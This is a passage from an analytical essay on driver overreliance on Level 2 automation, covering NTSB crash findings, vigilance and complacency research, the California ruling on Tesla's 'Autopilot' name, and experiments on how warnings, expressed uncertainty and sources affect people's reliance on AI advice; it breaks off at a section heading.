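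The test used one man, three inches taller than the driver, in a parked car. It shows that the flaw exists, but not how often it matters or what the driver was doing. Investigators never examined her phone. Phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, but they would not reveal the use of most apps. The NTSB concluded only that the flaw "would have permitted" her to use the phone without an alert.

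Elsewhere the NTSB went further and wrote that she had probably used the phone in this way "to avoid receiving distraction alerts". If so, this was deliberate misuse by someone who understood the system well enough to get round it. But the evidence for her motive is thin. She had received one alert, 26 seconds before the crash, and might have moved the phone because of it, but she might equally have held it there because it was comfortable. Investigators did not interview her and could not establish how well she knew BlueCruise, although they state later in their report that unfamiliarity was not a factor in either crash. She told the police that the car was in "auto drive", which does not suggest a precise understanding of Level 2.

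At 71 mph, the bend in the road gave the driver at most about five seconds' view of the stopped cars, and another car swerving around them may have reduced this. At the 45 mph limit, she would have had nearly eight seconds, and the Ford's collision systems would have been more likely to help. The car could read speed limit signs and adjust its speed to match, but Ford did not require drivers to use this feature with BlueCruise, and she almost certainly had it switched off. Even with it on, Ford let drivers set a speed 20 mph over the limit, so she could have driven through the work zone at 65.

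For new vehicles, the NTSB recommended that Ford tighten these speed settings, keep automatic braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and change the monitoring to add up short glances and recognise phones. An impaired driver needs a different safeguard from a distracted one, because she may be unable to act on a warning. Congress had told regulators to require technology against drunk driving in new cars by November 2024, and the NTSB criticised NHTSA for missing the deadline.

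### How the probable causes divide driver and design

Put side by side, the six probable causes are less consistent than one might expect.

| Crash | What people did | What the design did |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Lorry driver failed to give way; car driver over-relied | Contributed by allowing long disengagement and use against guidance |
| Culver City, 2018 | Driver over-relied and used the system against guidance | Part of the cause: allowed disengagement |
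| Mountain View, 2018 | Driver was distracted and over-relied | Part of the cause: steered out of the lane. Contributed: ineffective monitoring |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Lorry driver failed to give way; car driver over-relied | Contributed by allowing disengagement and use outside the design domain |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Driver was distracted and over-relied; the other driver's drinking may have played a part | Contributed by failing to detect the stationary car |
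| Philadelphia, 2024 | Driver was impaired, distracted and speeding, and over-relied | Contributed by permitting excessive speed |

Every probable cause in the table includes driver overreliance and some feature of the design. Oddly, the last two rows leave out Ford's driver monitoring, even though the NTSB found that it did "not effectively mitigate" distraction and had far better evidence of this than it ever had about Tesla's. One possible reason is that Ford's camera was a clear improvement on a torque sensor. Another is that investigators could not show that better monitoring would have changed the outcome, particularly with a drunk driver. Anyone who read only the probable causes would think that Ford's monitoring mattered less than the detailed findings suggest.

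The NTSB (2026) put overreliance in the headline of a press release, but its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, addressed her remarks to manufacturers and regulators, who "must ensure these technologies are designed, monitored and implemented" safely. The headline and the remarks are consistent, since explaining a crash is a separate matter from preventing the next one.

It is harder to establish that a driver was over-relying on the automation. In several of the Tesla cases, investigators inferred that the driver had stopped paying attention because he didn't react to an obvious hazard in time. But people in ordinary cars also look at their phones and hit things. Showing that automation was responsible would require evidence that the same driver would have paid more attention without it. The San Antonio evidence comes closest, because the driver kept looking away for longer than most people would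 dare while steering for themselves. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and had a phone, and might have crashed in any car.

### Crashes in which the driver's own action dominated

Some crashes that look like automation failures have other causes. In April 2021, a Tesla left a residential street in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and caught fire, killing both men inside. Local police initially said nobody was in the driver's seat, and many people concluded that Autopilot had been driving. The NTSB found that the driver was in his seat, had accelerated hard and was not using Autopilot. It attributed the crash to his speed and loss of control while impaired by alcohol and sedating antihistamines.

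In another Texas crash, in 2026, a car hit a house after its driver pressed the accelerator. A driver who does this is giving the car a command, whereas the San Antonio driver was leaving a task to it. A camera that checks where drivers look would do little to stop them from pressing the wrong pedal. Such crashes may still justify a different safeguard, such as software that checks whether the driver meant to accelerate fully towards a wall, but overreliance would not be the reason for it.

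These cases are a useful check on the argument against designers. If investigators blamed the automation whenever a car had it, their findings about Autopilot and BlueCruise would be worth much less. In the Spring, Texas, crash, they examined the data and cleared the automation. First reports are unreliable whether they blame the automation or clear it, so a carmaker can reasonably ask people to wait for the vehicle's records before deciding what the vehicle did.

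### What six crashes cannot show

The NTSB investigates only a few road crashes and tends to choose ones that raise new safety problems, so its six reports can't show how common misuse is. All six drivers were inattentive, but that doesn't show how common misuse is either, because attentive drivers would usually have avoided the crash.

Suppose attentive drivers miss 1 in 10,000 of a system's failures, inattentive drivers miss half, and every miss causes a crash. If drivers are inattentive during 1 percent of failures, about 98 percent of crashes will involve inattention. If they are inattentive during half of failures, the figure will be over 99.9 percent. Investigators would find inattention in nearly every crash in both cases, even though it is 50 times as common in the second.

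Reported crash counts don't reliably show which carmaker's system is safer. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford had reported 35. The NTSB thought the gap was too large to reflect safety alone. Tesla's cars usually notify the company of a crash automatically, but Ford had not designed its data collection to do this. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. A company that hears about so few of its crashes will look safer than it is and can more easily say that it could not foresee them.

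Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make carmakers report how far people drove with automation switched on. NHTSA did not do so. In 2026 the NTSB replaced that request with one about what cars should record in a crash, and the new request does not mention mileage.

Even a reliable crash rate wouldn't show whether these systems make driving safer on balance, because crash reports don't include the collisions that automation prevented. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash avoidance features such as automatic braking. The Level 2 systems did not lower crash rates further, and the institute concluded that they were mainly a convenience. If that holds more widely, carmakers can't excuse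 deaths from overreliance by pointing to lives saved by automated steering. But the cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and none were Teslas or Fords.

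## Whether people can supervise automation as they are told to

The argument for blaming the user assumes that he could do what the maker asked. In a Level 2 car, the maker asks the driver to watch the road for the whole trip while the car does most of the driving, and to step in at once on the rare occasions when it fails. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s and have found that people are not very good at it. That excuses a driver who loses concentration more than one who opens a game on his phone.

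### Watching for something that rarely happens

In experiments published in 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a clock face in small steps and report when it made a double jump. The longer they watched, the more jumps they missed, an effect now called the *vigilance decrement*. According to *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, an online summary of this research, rest and stimulation affected performance, and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman later traced the decrement to two causes. When events come fast and watchers have to hold a lot in memory, they get worse at telling a signal from everything else. In other conditions, they may see signals as well as before but want more evidence before reporting one.

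In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens to people who have to check up on a machine, which Mackworth's watchers did not. She used "irony" to mean a solution that makes the problem bigger. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) restates three of hers. Engineers automate a job because a machine does it more reliably or cheaply than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. They also leave that person the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, often without much support. And the more advanced the system becomes, the more depends on the person, who has to be skilled enough to recognise a fault and take over.

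A Level 2 driver is in much the same position. Drivers using Ford's cruise control, for example, had to notice stopped vehicles themselves when travelling at high speed.

The laboratory results seem to carry over to driving, at least in simulators, although a motorway is more interesting than Mackworth's clock and real drivers have their own lives at stake. During a 40-minute simulated drive in a partially automated car, people got worse at detecting hazards over time. They described the monitoring as hard and stressful, which suggests that they weren't simply taking it easy.

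Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, go further and call perfect vigilance "fundamentally impossible". They are probably right, but that doesn't settle who is at fault. We don't expect perfect vigilance from people driving ordinary cars, yet we still blame them if they aren't looking. To excuse the Level 2 driver, one has to show that supervising is harder than driving, or that people who try reasonably hard still fail at it.

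### An experiment with an unreliable assistant

The best-known experiment on complacency is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once on a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to keep the levels right, and watched four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and a computer detected and corrected most of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key.

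The researchers told the participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it and deal with whatever it missed.

For one group of participants, the computer's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of this group, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The two groups did about equally well in the first block, but in each of the next 11, the people with the changeable computer caught significantly more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the researchers switched the computer off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but didn't catch up.

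Parasuraman and his colleagues attributed this to the computer's consistency. They thought people formed a view of an unchanging machine early on and stopped revising it. Lack of skill doesn't explain the result, because both groups had been good at spotting faults when they did the whole job by hand. The computer's accuracy doesn't explain it either, because people whose computer missed seven faults in every block did no better than people whose computer missed two.

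In their 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people whose only task was watching the gauges detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. This is the most awkward result for driving, because a Level 2 driver officially has only one task, supervising the car. A carmaker could therefore say that the drivers who failed had given themselves a second task.

Monitoring the simulator was much easier than monitoring a car. A participant whose computer missed two faults per block had a failure to find every five minutes, while a driver may go weeks without one. The summary *Vigilance and Sustained Attention* describes a 1996 experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman in which people monitored poorly even when the automation failed just once. Having other tasks to do made their monitoring worse, but wasn't the whole cause.

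In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research that followed and concluded that automation complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. They found that both affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice doesn't cure complacency. Automation bias occurs in teams as well as individuals, and they found that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

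So a driver who becomes complacent isn't unusually careless, since trained professionals do the same. That only partly excuses the driver, because nearly everyone speeds occasionally too, and we still blame them for it. But a driver can stop speeding by deciding to, while deciding to pay attention works much less well if the review is right.

### Four weeks with a Volvo

In their first study, from 2021, Ian Reagan of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and his colleagues lent ten people a Volvo S90 for four weeks and filmed them driving it. The car had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that drivers are supposed to use with their hands on the wheel. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. By then they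 were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist on as when driving manually.

Ten drivers is a small sample, so *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed an updated version of the same data alongside two further groups, for a total of 29 drivers. The table gives the share of motorway driving time each group spent on distracting tasks that use the hands and usually the eyes, such as texting, eating or grooming.

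| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers, mostly the 2021 data) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled from the first two weeks to the next two. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. The reason for this difference is unclear because Volvo had changed the software between groups, and group C's training had stressed the system's benefits while the other groups' training had stressed its limits. Reagan said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that the technology "was linked to more distraction for all three".

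The percentages are less reliable than they look. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the second fortnight, so its 24.7 percent amounts to about nine minutes. Almost all of that was eating, grooming and similar activities, and hardly any involved a phone or the car's controls. The rise in group A could be due to chance. The figures also don't measure where people were looking, since a driver can eat while watching the road. For evidence on that, Reagan and colleagues cite other studies of drivers in real traffic, including those by Gaspar and Carney in 2019 and Morando and colleagues in 2021, which together found that people spend more time looking down or inside the car when partial automation is on.

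The drivers also decided when to switch Pilot Assist on, so the trials cannot fully show whether it caused their distraction. Someone who wants to unwrap a sandwich might turn it on first. In that case, the automation made the distraction easier but did not cause an attentive driver to lose focus.

The first two weeks in the table are the most useful for judging fault. During that time, groups A and B ate and used their phones less with Pilot Assist on than when driving by hand. So they were able to leave food and phones alone, but a few weeks later they often didn't. Saying that these drivers couldn't comply seems too generous, but saying that they chose not to ignores how their habits changed after a few weeks with a car that could nearly always handle the driving.

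### Drivers who were looking and still crashed

Other drivers fail even when they are watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers whose car did not handle the object for them, 21 (28 percent) crashed while looking straight at it.

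Reminders to supervise had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers had also told some of them about the system's limits and their own responsibilities, but neither measure prevented these crashes. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had seen the object but had not understood that they needed to act, presumably because they expected the car to. A later analysis supports this conclusion, finding that only drivers with high trust in the car crashed and that some of them hit the object without ever touching the wheel.

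With 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19 to 39 percent. People may also be more relaxed on a test track than on a motorway, since they can reasonably assume that a research team won't let them get hurt. Even so, the result suggests that supervising a car takes more than looking out of the windscreen, because these 21 people were looking where the manual would have told them to look.

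Even a driver who understands the need to act may sometimes have too little time. In a 2023 simulator study, *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people were using a Level 2 system when it reached its limit in a bend. All 32 crossed into the oncoming lane. They first had to get their hands back on the wheel, and their steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds. At 60 mph, a car travels roughly 100 to 150 feet in that time.

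In a second test, the car braked hard for no reason. Drivers could override the brakes by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 didn't manage to. Half of the 32 had been given the kind of information in a real owner's manual. The researchers, who were interested in how courts reconstruct accidents, suggested that the law should reconsider how quickly it expects such drivers to react.

It is hard to say that a driver should have done something that nobody in a test could do. But the researchers tested only one bend in one simulator, so their result doesn't show that drivers can't recover from most failures of Level 2 systems. The Mountain View driver had twice corrected his car in time. Whether a driver could have responded in time is a factual question about each failure, and it can't be settled by saying that the driver can always take over.

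### Eighteen thousand harmless lapses

People steering by hand get quick feedback when they look away. The car starts to drift within a few seconds, and they look up. When the car steers itself, it doesn't drift, so they don't get this feedback.

Suppose a car needs its driver to step in once in every 50 hours of use, at moments he can't predict, and he looks away for ten seconds at a time. On average, he will look away 18,000 times, for a total of 50 hours, before a lapse coincides with a failure. Each of those earlier lapses lets him read a message or finish a coffee, and none harms him. If he judges by experience, he'll conclude that looking away is safe.

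A person supervising automation may not learn much from the failures he sees. He notices them because he was watching, so he can come to believe that he always catches them. In a laboratory study of brief driving scenes, people missed more than half of the hazards when hazards were rare, which suggests that he misses some.

People also tend to direct their attention where it gets results. In Parasuraman's simulator, the joystick task went wrong as soon as people neglected it, whereas the gauges mostly stayed correct without attention. Similarly, drivers nearly always find something new when they look at a phone, but rarely when they look at the road ahead.

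This mechanism probably explains why trust can build so fast, and it also suggests how to slow it down. The participants whose computer kept changing stayed alert, and a driver whose car asked for help every few minutes might too, although few people would pay extra for such a car.

### When missing a failure is not complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers had not shown anyone to be complacent. They pointed out that a person with several things to watch can look at only one at a time. How often he should look at each depends on how often it goes wrong and how much harm a missed fault would do. If an automated system almost never fails, he should look at it only occasionally, and he'll then miss some of its failures even if he divides his attention perfectly. A missed failure therefore doesn't by itself show that he was complacent. To show that, one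 has to work out how often he should have looked and show that he looked less often.

Parasuraman's experiment counted missed failures but didn't compare how people monitored the automation with how they should have. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* later tried to supply a standard for that comparison in this kind of flight simulation. In the model, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they should have. But they became more efficient over time, and one would expect the opposite if they were growing complacent.

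Moray and Inagaki's argument also doesn't easily explain one of Parasuraman's own results. If the constant group had been sensibly saving its attention for the joystick and the fuel, it should have done better at those tasks than the group that kept checking the gauges, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference.

The objection helps excuse a user who checks a reliable system about as often as its reliability warrants but happens to miss a failure. He has made no mistake, so it would be wrong to blame him. But how often he should check also depends on the stakes. Missing a fault on a simulated gauge loses a few points, while missing a car on a motorway can kill someone, so a driver who weighs that risk properly will look at the road nearly all the time. Even frequent looks may not be enough if each is as short as the San Antonio driver's were.

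The objection also poses a problem for makers who tell drivers to watch the road at all times. If the stakes justify constant watching, the maker is relying on drivers to do something that people seldom do for long. Otherwise, the instruction demands more than safety requires, and a driver who breaks it hasn't necessarily been careless.

### Complacency as a label

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made the more basic criticism that complacency is a "folk model", an everyday notion that researchers have borrowed without breaking it down into things they can measure. If the only sign that a driver was complacent is that he missed the lorry, calling him complacent doesn't explain why he missed it. They also said that such notions can't be disproved and that people stretch them to situations they don't fit. They wanted researchers to spend less time inferring states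 of mind and more time describing what people do.

*Do you trust me?*, a 2023 study, examined how drivers respond when a car swerves to avoid a hazard. A hidden experimenter steered from the back seat while the participants believed the car was driving itself. Most of them didn't intervene, and the researchers took this to mean that a couple of hours on public roads had been enough for them to trust the car. But the researchers hadn't asked them about trust. The participants might have trusted the car or been too surprised to move, and keeping still may also have been sensible, since the car was already avoiding the hazard.

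The charge that claims about complacency can't be disproved seems too strong. American aviation researchers tested the idea in the 1980s by having people monitor simulated air traffic with a computer aid that occasionally failed. They expected the aid to make people less alert and less likely to catch the problems it missed, but the results did not support this. Parasuraman's prediction about constant reliability could have failed in the same way. The Volvo trials don't depend on the concept, since the analysts recorded phone use, eating and what drivers did with their hands, which is roughly what Dekker and Hollnagel asked for.

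The criticism does apply to investigations and trials. The word "complacency" has long had moral overtones. In the 1970s, the manual for NASA's aviation incident reporting system defined it as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance". A crash report that calls a driver complacent can therefore seem to identify a character flaw when investigators have established only that he didn't brake.

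But the criticism of "complacency" as a label also applies to a plaintiff who says that Autopilot lulled the driver into complacency. Without evidence that the automation changed what the driver did, the label supports neither the driver's excuse nor the claim against the maker.

### Drifting off and choosing to look away

The 2022 paper *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* points out that drivers stop paying attention to the road in at least two ways. Some choose to pick up a phone or play with the entertainment system. Others lose focus unintentionally, because supervising a car is monotonous and their minds wander.

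Drivers have a strong excuse for mind-wandering, since they don't choose it and usually notice it only after it has happened. They could still be at fault if they ignored an earlier warning, as a man is to blame for falling asleep at the wheel if he felt himself nodding off and drove on. But a Level 2 driver mostly gets no such warning. Boredom doesn't feel dangerous in the way that sleepiness does, and after 18,000 harmless lapses he will have learned not to worry about it. The maker is in a better position to know the danger, at least if it records how drivers behave. So it seems fair to blame the driver a little for a lapse, and more if he has already had a fright and carried on as before.

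A driver who looks at the hazard and waits for the car to react has about as strong an excuse. He has done the part of the job he can consciously control, and his mistake was to expect too much of the car. How bad that mistake was depends on what he had reason to believe about the car.

The research is a much weaker excuse for someone who was playing a game. Mackworth's and Parasuraman's experiments don't suggest that people are unable to leave a phone alone, and the Volvo drivers in groups A and B mostly managed it for two weeks. Drivers also seem to know when they have chosen to do something else, which is easier for them to report than a lapse of attention. In an IIHS survey, regular users of three partial automation systems said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted, according to Reuters' *Many U.S. drivers treat partially automated cars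 as self-driving* (2022).

Hollnagel and Dekker argue that work as people do it always differs from work as designers imagine it, and that breaking the rules is sometimes safer than following them. They describe anaesthetic teams who reconfigured a new monitor before every operation because they couldn't otherwise follow rapid changes in a patient's blood pressure. Their example doesn't help defend a driver who plays a game, because the teams were making up for a weakness in the design for the patient's sake, and the driver isn't correcting a weakness or protecting anyone.

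Some cases fall in between. The San Antonio driver was looking for directions, which is at least part of getting somewhere. Habit can also make a choice feel less deliberate. After the Mountain View driver had opened his game on several commutes in a row, opening it again may have taken little thought. This makes his behaviour easier to understand and much easier for a carmaker to predict. It doesn't excuse him much, because he had decided to start playing and could have stopped on any morning before he set off.

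## Whether stating a system's limits changes how people rely on it

Blaming users because they were informed of a system's limits makes sense only if the maker's statements did inform them. A warning can prevent harm only if users notice it, understand it, believe it, remember it at the right moment and act on it. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) writes that models of how people respond to warnings usually describe three of these steps (noticing, understanding and acting). Belief and memory probably matter more when someone uses a system every day for years.

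Warnings can fail at any of these steps. The driver in *Benavides* never read the manual, so he missed its warnings. Ford's manual had two conflicting passages about stationary vehicles, so even someone who read it could easily have misunderstood them. Drivers are least likely to believe warnings about a good system, since every uneventful trip is evidence against the manual. A driver may also read about a limit on the day he buys the car and have to remember it two years later, at 70 mph. The Mountain View driver got through most of the steps, since he knew both his duty and the danger at that spot, but he still had a game open.

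If 90 percent of users get through each of the five steps, 59 percent get through all of them. At 80 percent per step, 33 percent do. These figures are invented, and they treat the steps as independent. In practice, someone who reads a warning carefully is probably also more likely to remember it. Even so, larger type helps mainly with the first step, and many of the losses come later.

### What drivers infer from a name

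A product's name is the one statement about it that nearly every user notices. In a 2018 telephone survey reported in *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020), interviewers asked 2,005 American drivers what they thought was safe to do while using Level 2 systems, giving them each system's name but not its brand. According to Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests*, 48 percent thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33 percent for Nissan's "ProPilot Assist" and 21 percent for "Traffic Jam Assist", a name that Audi and Acura used.

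The names also misled people about which system least required hands on the wheel. According to The Truth About Cars' *Some Drivers Still Oblivious About Automated Systems, IIHS Faults the Name Game* (2019), Cadillac's Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who let go of the wheel, because it used a camera to check where they were looking. Yet no more than 33 percent of people thought hands-off driving was safe with Super Cruise.

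These were drivers in general, judging a system by its name alone. A Tesla owner has also seen the on-screen notice and experienced the car's mistakes. But the study cited by the Government Accountability Office found that owners don't always know their car's limits. Dashboard messages may not make those limits clear either. NOLN's *IIHS Report* (2019) describes a companion study in which drivers did not always understand important information on the system's display.

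The survey didn't measure whether a name changes how people drive. The closest evidence is the experiment by Russell and colleagues, in which drivers whose training had exaggerated the system's abilities were more likely to take their hands off the wheel on public roads. Drivers learn much less from a name than from a training session, but they hear the name far more often.

### California's case against Tesla

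California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading buyers with its product names. After a hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge agreed and wrote that Tesla was following an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The DMV adopted the judge's findings on December 16, 2025, and announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that Tesla had broken state law by using both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing.

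The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The California DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot", according to its *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*. On February 17, 2026, the DMV decided that Tesla had done enough to keep its sales licence. By then Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing and was describing Full Self-Driving as "supervised", according to ClickOrlando's *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026).

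The ruling weakens Tesla's defence that it told drivers the system's limits. If a company puts more than 50 warnings in a manual but advertises the system under a misleading name, many drivers will know only the name. The driver in *Benavides* did not read the manual, but he almost certainly knew the system was called "Autopilot".

However, a name can break consumer law without causing crashes, and the ruling is not evidence that drivers of renamed cars pay more attention. The new wording also comes late for longtime users, who will have learned what to expect mostly from using the system.

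### A general reminder to check

Warnings are easier to test on AI advice than on driving, because researchers can show people the same answer with and without a warning and count how many follow it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test and to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. They answered each question alone, saw advice from a language model and then answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was wrong about half the time. For one group, all the advice ended with a reminder that the model might not know the full context and that they should verify what it said.

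The reminder helped on the logic questions. When the advice differed from their first answer, people without the reminder switched to good advice 66 percent of the time and to bad advice 56 percent of the time. With the reminder, these figures were 71 and 44 percent. The ratio of the two rates rose from 1.17 to 1.62, which was statistically significant. On the jars, the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio.

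This is an encouraging result for a single sentence, though people still took bad advice nearly half the time. The experiment's design also favored the reminder, because participants had to think about each question before they saw the advice, whereas many people ask a chatbot first. Participants saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that it may lose its effect with long use, as people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false.

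Todkar tested whether a disclaimer's position matters by asking 52 people to rate short paragraphs of advice that had a disclaimer in small type, in bold, or in a banner at the top, or had no disclaimer. Position made no significant difference to how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them. But the measure was poor, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the highest rating for any position, 3.40. One participant felt more confident in the information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. This is only one person's comment, but it shows how a warning could increase trust.

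### Doubt about a particular answer

A chatbot can also express doubt about one answer and not another. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an invented AI search engine that got four of the eight right. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…".

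| | Plain answers | Some answers with "I'm not sure" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 58.4% |
| Correct overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 64.7% |

When the AI expressed doubt, people regained almost half of the accuracy they otherwise lost on questions it got wrong. They still did worse on those questions than people without the AI, probably because they did less research of their own. About 93 percent of answers in the group without AI drew on the person's own internet search, compared with 19 percent in the group that saw the AI's answers without any expressed doubt.

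In this experiment, a right answer from the plain system raised people's accuracy by about 11 percentage points, while a wrong one lowered it by about 32. The system would therefore have to be right about 75 percent of the time to avoid lowering people's accuracy overall. With some expressions of doubt, that threshold would be about 58 percent. This calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate system the same way.

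The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt gave no clue about which answers were wrong. It may have worked partly by making people warier of the whole system. When the AI was wrong but expressed no doubt, people who had seen doubt in other answers were correct 43.6 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent for people who saw only plain answers. Random doubt is unlikely to work for long, though, because people can learn that the answers expressing it are as accurate as the others.

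The wording matters too. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but…") had a weaker effect on agreement and accuracy, and neither change was statistically significant. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers phrased with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 percent for "I am certain it's". People respond to stated confidence, which is dangerous if the system sounds certain but is wrong.

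More detail about an AI's uncertainty is not always better. In the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding its errors. Coarser marking, at the level of relations, led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

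### Explanations and sources

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether seeing an AI system's reasons helps people catch its mistakes. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered law school entrance questions. The AI was about as accurate as they were. People who worked with it saw its recommendation and its stated confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

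On the beer reviews, people alone were 82 percent accurate and the AI alone was 84 percent accurate. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88 percent. The AI's advice clearly helped, but everyone who saw a recommendation also saw the confidence figure, so the experiment can't show how much that figure contributed.

Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The book reviews were an exception, possibly because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help. The researchers also tried an explanation that gave reasons for the alternative whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve, because rejecting a wrong answer helps only if one can find the right one.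 A meta-analysis of more than 300 results, quoted in Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, also found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well people and AI performed together.

Sources did better in an experiment that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an invented chatbot, and varied whether each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

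| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though people clicked a link only about a quarter of the time.

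People relied less on wrong answers that contained contradictions than on wrong answers with consistent explanations. For example, one wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that showed otherwise. This finding offers little reassurance, because a better chatbot will presumably contradict itself less often, including when it is wrong.

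### A friendly voice and an official one

People may also judge advice by who seems to be giving it. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) showed 61 community health workers in rural India mock-ups of four chatbots with the same medical content. One presented its advice as the experience of a fellow health worker, and another as health department guidelines.

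The workers strongly preferred the fellow worker, which won 53 of its 61 comparisons, while the health department won 11. But they were willing to follow 90 percent of the fellow worker's wrong advice on routine questions and all of it on harder ones, compared with 9 and 7 percent of the health department's. They still followed about 90 percent of the health department's correct advice. The measured gap is far too large to be due to chance, though the true gap could be much smaller because each percentage is based on only about 15 decisions.

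An official tone won't always make people more careful. These workers had official training, and some said the formal style made them stop and compare the advice with what they knew. Someone without that training might obey without checking. The experiment also suggests that a company could end up with the least safe version of its chatbot if it chooses the personality users say they like best.

### What the useful disclosures had in common

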